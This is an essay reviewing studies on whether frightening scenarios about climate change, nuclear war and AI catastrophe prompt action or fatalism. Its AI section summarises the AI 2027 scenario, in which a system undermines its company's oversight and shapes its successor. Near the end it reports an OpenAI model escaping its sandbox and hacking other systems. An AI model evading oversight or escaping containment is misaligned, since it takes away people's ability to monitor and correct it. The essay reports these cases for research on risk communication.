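Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith studied fatalism across countries in *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019). People who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less likely to say they had changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to limit climate change. This fits the concern that fatalism discourages action, but there are two other possible explanations. Someone who thinks the climate changes naturally may well call it unstoppable without despairing. And someone who doesn't want to pay more for electricity has a motive to decide that paying would be pointless.

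Thompson's focus groups show more directly how fatalism might develop. One participant, who wasn't involved in activism, had wanted to do more for the environment when younger, "when I still felt, like, there was hope", but felt a sense of doom after hearing about the 1.5°C limit and more negative news. Others in the same groups felt powerless next to governments and oil companies, and some had stopped thinking about the subject. The activists also saw climate change as a problem caused by powerful institutions, but took that as a reason to campaign.

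These accounts come from a couple of dozen people, who may be wrong about why they changed. People often care less about a cause as they get older and busier, and may blame the news instead. Many of the non-activists also mentioned obstacles that a hopeful scenario wouldn't remove, such as cost, lack of time and not knowing anyone who took part.

### Who is most at risk?

Ordinary concern about climate change doesn't seem to harm people's mental health. Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025), in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, used data on 5,146 people in England from a study that has followed them since before birth. When participants were about 30, 41% were very concerned about climate change. After adjusting for earlier mental health and things like income and personality, the researchers found little evidence that concern led to more depression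 or anxiety one to two years later. They stress that this may not apply to severe climate anxiety. Only about 8% of participants had complete data, so the result also depends partly on how the researchers handled missing data.

Some groups are more likely to be anxious about the climate, most clearly young adults. In the UK survey, the odds of having high climate anxiety rather than none fell by about 6% with each year of age, so a 25-year-old had about six times the odds of an equally concerned 55-year-old. A meta-analysis described in Carbon Brief's *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* found that women and people with left-wing views are also more likely to be anxious. Many climate films attract these same groups.

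Teenagers may also find it harder to turn anxiety into action. In the 2026 meta-analysis of behaviour, the correlation between the two was 0.18 among adolescents and 0.30 among adults. This may be because teenagers have fewer ways to act. A 15-year-old, for example, can't vote and doesn't decide how their home is heated.

People who have lived through a disaster are the other main group. *Scoping review*, a 2026 overview of research on children and young adults, found eight studies that linked experiences such as floods, wildfires and hurricanes to more climate anxiety, in countries including Bangladesh, Tanzania and Canada. For someone whose home has flooded, a realistic picture of water in the street also recalls something that happened to them. Writing about a frightening experience, the exercise that made Texans most anxious, would also be the hardest one for such a person.

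Almost three-quarters of the studies in the meta-analysis that Carbon Brief describes come from the Global North, according to idw's *Study* (2025), so researchers know least about the places where disasters do the most harm. A campaigner in Dhaka therefore can't assume that a scenario Londoners tolerated will be safe to use there.

None of these studies gave a dystopian scenario to people who were already highly anxious and then followed them for months, so the size of the risk is unknown. Some precautions take little effort. For example, a teacher who wants to show a class a film about a flooded 2055 can tell pupils beforehand what it contains, let anyone who has been through a flood do something else, and ask the class about the film again a few weeks later.

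## Do the findings hold for nuclear war and artificial intelligence?

Climate change does its damage over decades, and many people have already felt it in some form. A nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon, and nobody has lived through an AI system escaping human control. Campaigners use scenarios about these dangers too, but they have far fewer studies to guide them.

### Sudden, unfamiliar and hard to act on

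Climate scenarios are usually set far in the future, but a nuclear war could start this week, so a scenario about one has little distance in time to remove. Nuclear war feels remote because it seems unlikely. If picturing an event makes it seem more likely, as it did in Carroll's election experiment, a vivid scenario should make nuclear war feel closer more easily than it makes 2050 feel closer.

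Fatalism about nuclear war should also take a different form from fatalism about climate change. Some warming has already happened, so people can argue about whether it's too late. With a war that hasn't started, they can argue instead that it's bound to come eventually. Suppose the chance of war is 1% a year, an invented figure. The chance of war within fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If arms treaties halved the yearly chance, the fifty-year figure would fall to 22%. Over the very long run, the chance approaches 100% with or without the treaties, so someone who thinks only that far ahead will miss how much they achieved.

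Lack of experience with a risk could make people either harder or easier to influence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, which should make an AI takeover feel remote. But people who know little about a risk may also be easier to influence, as Ashkinaze and colleagues' results with satellite cyberattack stories suggested. People have also seen an AI takeover in *The Terminator*, and may think of a serious scenario as science fiction too.

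A homeowner can clear the gutters before fire season, but nobody can do much at home about a missile or a badly designed AI system. In Witte's model, this lack of protective options makes people likely to avoid thinking about the threat. Almost everything a citizen can do is political, such as voting, writing letters and protesting, so a scenario's effect should depend heavily on whether people think politicians listen.

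### The night 80 million people watched a nuclear war

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack and its effects on people in Kansas and Missouri. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) say that over 80 million people watched and that many people had expected the film to shift public attitudes to the arms race. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, before and after the broadcast. The article's subtitle describes the results as "unexpected", which suggests the predicted shift didn't happen.

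Surveying people on a single evening leaves little time for other news to change their minds, a problem that spoiled part of Howell's study of *The Age of Stupid*. But it measures only their first reaction, so a viewer who lay awake that night and later joined a peace group would count as unchanged. People willing to answer a pollster's questions straight after watching a city destroyed on screen may also be calmer than those who don't pick up the phone.

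Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) allowed more time in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked about things the opinion polls had neglected, including how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They argue that the polls gave the wrong impression of the film's impact. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that the film brought the issue to public attention and mobilised people. The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment because people chose whether to watch, and heavy publicity in the weeks around the broadcast also reached those who didn't.

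Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing them how to remove the threat. Witte published a similar theory seven years later. Steyaert gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates, some of whom had watched the film. If about half had, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more, so it could neither confirm the prediction nor rule it out.

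If *The Day After* did move people, Trippenbach and colleagues think it was because the danger was not entirely new to them. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it fits Europe better than Kansas, which had not been bombed. Comparing older viewers with younger ones, or veterans with non-veterans, would be a better test.

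The best-known viewer of *The Day After* was President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He took a more conciliatory approach to Moscow from that autumn, and people often credit the film. The historian interviewed in Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* is more cautious and sees the film as reflecting the mood of the time. Even if it did change Reagan's mind, a president can act on fear in ways that ordinary viewers can't, so his reaction is a poor guide to theirs. Audience size isn't much of a guide either, for this film or for recent nuclear thrillers such as Netflix's *A House of Dynamite* (2025).

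### One minute of nuclear winter

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists call this nuclear winter and disagree about how severe it would be. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested whether knowing about it changes what people want their government to do.

The experiment had 3,000 participants, half in the UK and half in the US. Everyone read two invented news reports dated July 2023, six months in the future. In the first, Ukrainian missiles struck deep inside Russia. In the second, Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants then said how far they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia. Beforehand, a randomly chosen half had looked for a minute at two infographics about nuclear winter,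 based on a study's estimate that a full-scale war between the US and Russia would starve about five billion people.

| Support for a nuclear strike | Without infographics | With infographics |
|---|---|---|
| All UK participants | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| All US participants | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| UK Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |
| US Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |

Ingram describes the overall falls as 13% in the UK and 16% in the US, but these are relative figures. The actual drops are about 3 and 4 percentage points. The report states that its figures are statistically significant, but neither country's overall drop is significant alone. If the infographics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the American one about 8 times in 100, and the British one about 15 times in 100. Combining the two countries gives a stronger result, which chance would produce about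 twice in 100.

The summary highlights that support for a strike fell by a third among people who voted for the governing parties. In the US, the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30, while the number in the whole sample fell by only 27, so support among other Americans didn't fall. Democrats may have been more willing to believe the infographics, but a pattern found in only one party needs to be replicated before anyone bases a campaign on it.

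The groups also differed in more than the infographics. People who saw them had first estimated how many would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a war involving thousands of weapons, while the control group went straight to the news reports. Thinking about mass death might make people less willing to support a nuclear strike even if they never learned about the smoke. A control group that made the same estimates and then saw infographics about blast damage would separate the effect of making the estimates from the effect of learning about the smoke.

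Still, the result is more encouraging than that of the Spanish experiments, in which worse climate projections made no difference to policy support. One likely reason is that the information was new. Only 3.2% of the British participants and 7.5% of the Americans said recent media or culture had given them a good understanding of nuclear winter. A separate survey, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority in US Want to Learn More About Nuclear Policy*, found that only 43% of Americans felt even somewhat familiar with the effects of nuclear weapons. Another likely reason is that the remedy was unusually clear. Someone who fears that a nuclear exchange will cause a famine can oppose firing back, whereas someone who fears 4°C of warming has to believe that a long series of measures involving taxes and power stations will work.

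Every participant read the scenario, so the experiment tested the effect of the information about nuclear winter, not the effect of the scenario. Ingram also didn't ask how close a nuclear war felt or whether people thought one was inevitable.

### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is probably the best-known scenario about artificial intelligence. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while the humans in charge lose track of what the systems are doing. One system, Agent-4, begins to undermine the company's oversight and prepares to shape its own successor. AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best human AI researchers, and then people in general, all within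 months in 2027.

The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, though a few people gain enormous power. The outcome depends on a decision, so the bad future is avoidable.

Like the Glastonbury bulletin, *AI 2027* is a data-driven scenario, but its numbers are less reliable. The forecasts behind it depend on recent trends and on judgement about whether those trends will continue, whereas the Met Office's model uses well-tested physics. The *AI 2027* forecasts have also changed several times.

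According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that worked with the group, three of the authors moved their forecasts towards later dates during 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported this as a delay of autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project said that such reports, including a Guardian article with nearly the same headline, contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo had already pointed out that even at publication the authors expected these events later than 2027.

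The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event the scenario places in October 2027, thirty months after its publication, would happen between January and November 2028.

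An error of a year or so is small for a forecast like this, but a near date creates a problem that climate scenarios mostly avoid. Nobody can check the Glastonbury bulletin until 2050, but a reader who took *AI 2027* as a prophecy may decide in 2027 that the danger was imaginary because the predicted events are late.

Trippenbach and colleagues also worry that people find the pace of *AI 2027* unrealistic because they underestimate exponential growth. This bias is well documented, but the researchers didn't test whether it affects the scenario's readers. No controlled study seems to have measured the scenario's effect on readers. Press coverage shows that editors found it interesting. If a minister quoted it, or technology shares fell after a chapter went viral, that would show something about politicians or investors. It wouldn't show whether ordinary readers felt closer to the danger or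 lost hope.

### Headlines, articles and a talk

Controlled experiments have tested shorter messages about AI catastrophe. The largest study tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

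The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after allowing for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

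So concern about one danger of AI doesn't seem to reduce concern about another. But five headlines are very different from a scenario with characters and a plot, and none of the 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi list measures fatalism.

Longer texts have also frightened people without any clear sign of making them withdraw. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.) About 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and 9% of its readers gave the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development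 the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support for the regulator was highest with the hopeful article, perhaps because it convinced more readers that regulation would work, but the differences between the three could be due to chance.

Readers of both the frightening and the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would read or talk more about the subject, the opposite of avoiding it. The dissertation tested a great many outcomes, as its author admits. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

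The closest evidence of lost hope comes from Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral texts about AI, but 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these 97 thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. In Witte's terms, the packet seems to have lowered response efficacy, because testing is one of the main remedies available. A person who stops trusting tests may conclude that nothing will help or decide that companies should stop building the most powerful systems.

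The drop in trust may not be real, though. People answered one set of questions about testing before reading the packet and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, trust would appear to fall whatever people read. Readers of neutral texts answered the same questions, so Hou and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing the two groups' changes, but they only tested whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

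A live event produced similar alarm. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

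This audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, the survey had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the questions. The survey is still useful here because it asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person can answer 95% under that assumption and still believe that governments could prevent the disaster, so the high numbers aren't a sign of fatalism. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%.

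### Why extinction comes last

Messages about extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about AI, shown four at a time, and pick those most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

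This method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them, but it can't show that any message works, since one would come first even if all 18 were useless. It also relies on people to predict what would move them, which the Edinburgh cinemagoers did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that campaign or advise on communication and policy, and they present the ranking as support for a strategy they favour.

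*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a randomised trial with similar results. The British research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were more willing to act if they thought the harm would happen soon or felt concern for others.

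In the climate experiments, changing the date of a harm rarely made much difference. Timing seems to matter more in this trial, but the trial compared different harms rather than the same harm at different dates. A data centre that uses up a town's water is closer in time than extinction, but it is also easier to picture, to blame on someone and to stop at a council meeting. Any of these differences could explain the trial's result. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to describe the same AI disaster in 2028 and in 2060.

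The rankings are also consistent with the experiments on fear, because reading about extinction can increase support for a pause compared with reading nothing, yet increase it less than reading about jobs does. Different harms also lead people to want different things. Someone who signs a petition about a data centre's water use hasn't asked for limits on AI systems that could escape control. The LessWrong post argues that narrow campaigns can produce broader safeguards, but concedes that this is the least proven part of its case.

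### Opinion in 2026

Recent polls show unease about AI but not its cause. In June, *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presented a King's College London study of 2,000 UK adults in which only 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity. A Gallup poll in May, cited in the LessWrong post, found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near where they live. We can't infer much about fear of extinction from either figure, since people may be thinking of their jobs or electricity bills.

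Trends are also hard to read. The LessWrong post reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and attributes the finding to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for that foundation, describe such concern as steady at around 60%. Different questions probably explain the conflict, but showing that extinction warnings have worn the public out would require asking the same question repeatedly, as well as asking directly about fatalism. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. That is sensible if such stories cause resignation, but the experiments on AI haven't shown that they do.

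AI is also becoming more familiar. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions moment by moment. The most persuasive sequence in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) began with present problems such as jobs and privacy. It then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophe. Focus groups can't show how much the order mattered. But a writer who wants readers to believe in Agent-4 can now start with something that has already happened, as the makers of the 2056 heatwave did with the summer of 1976.
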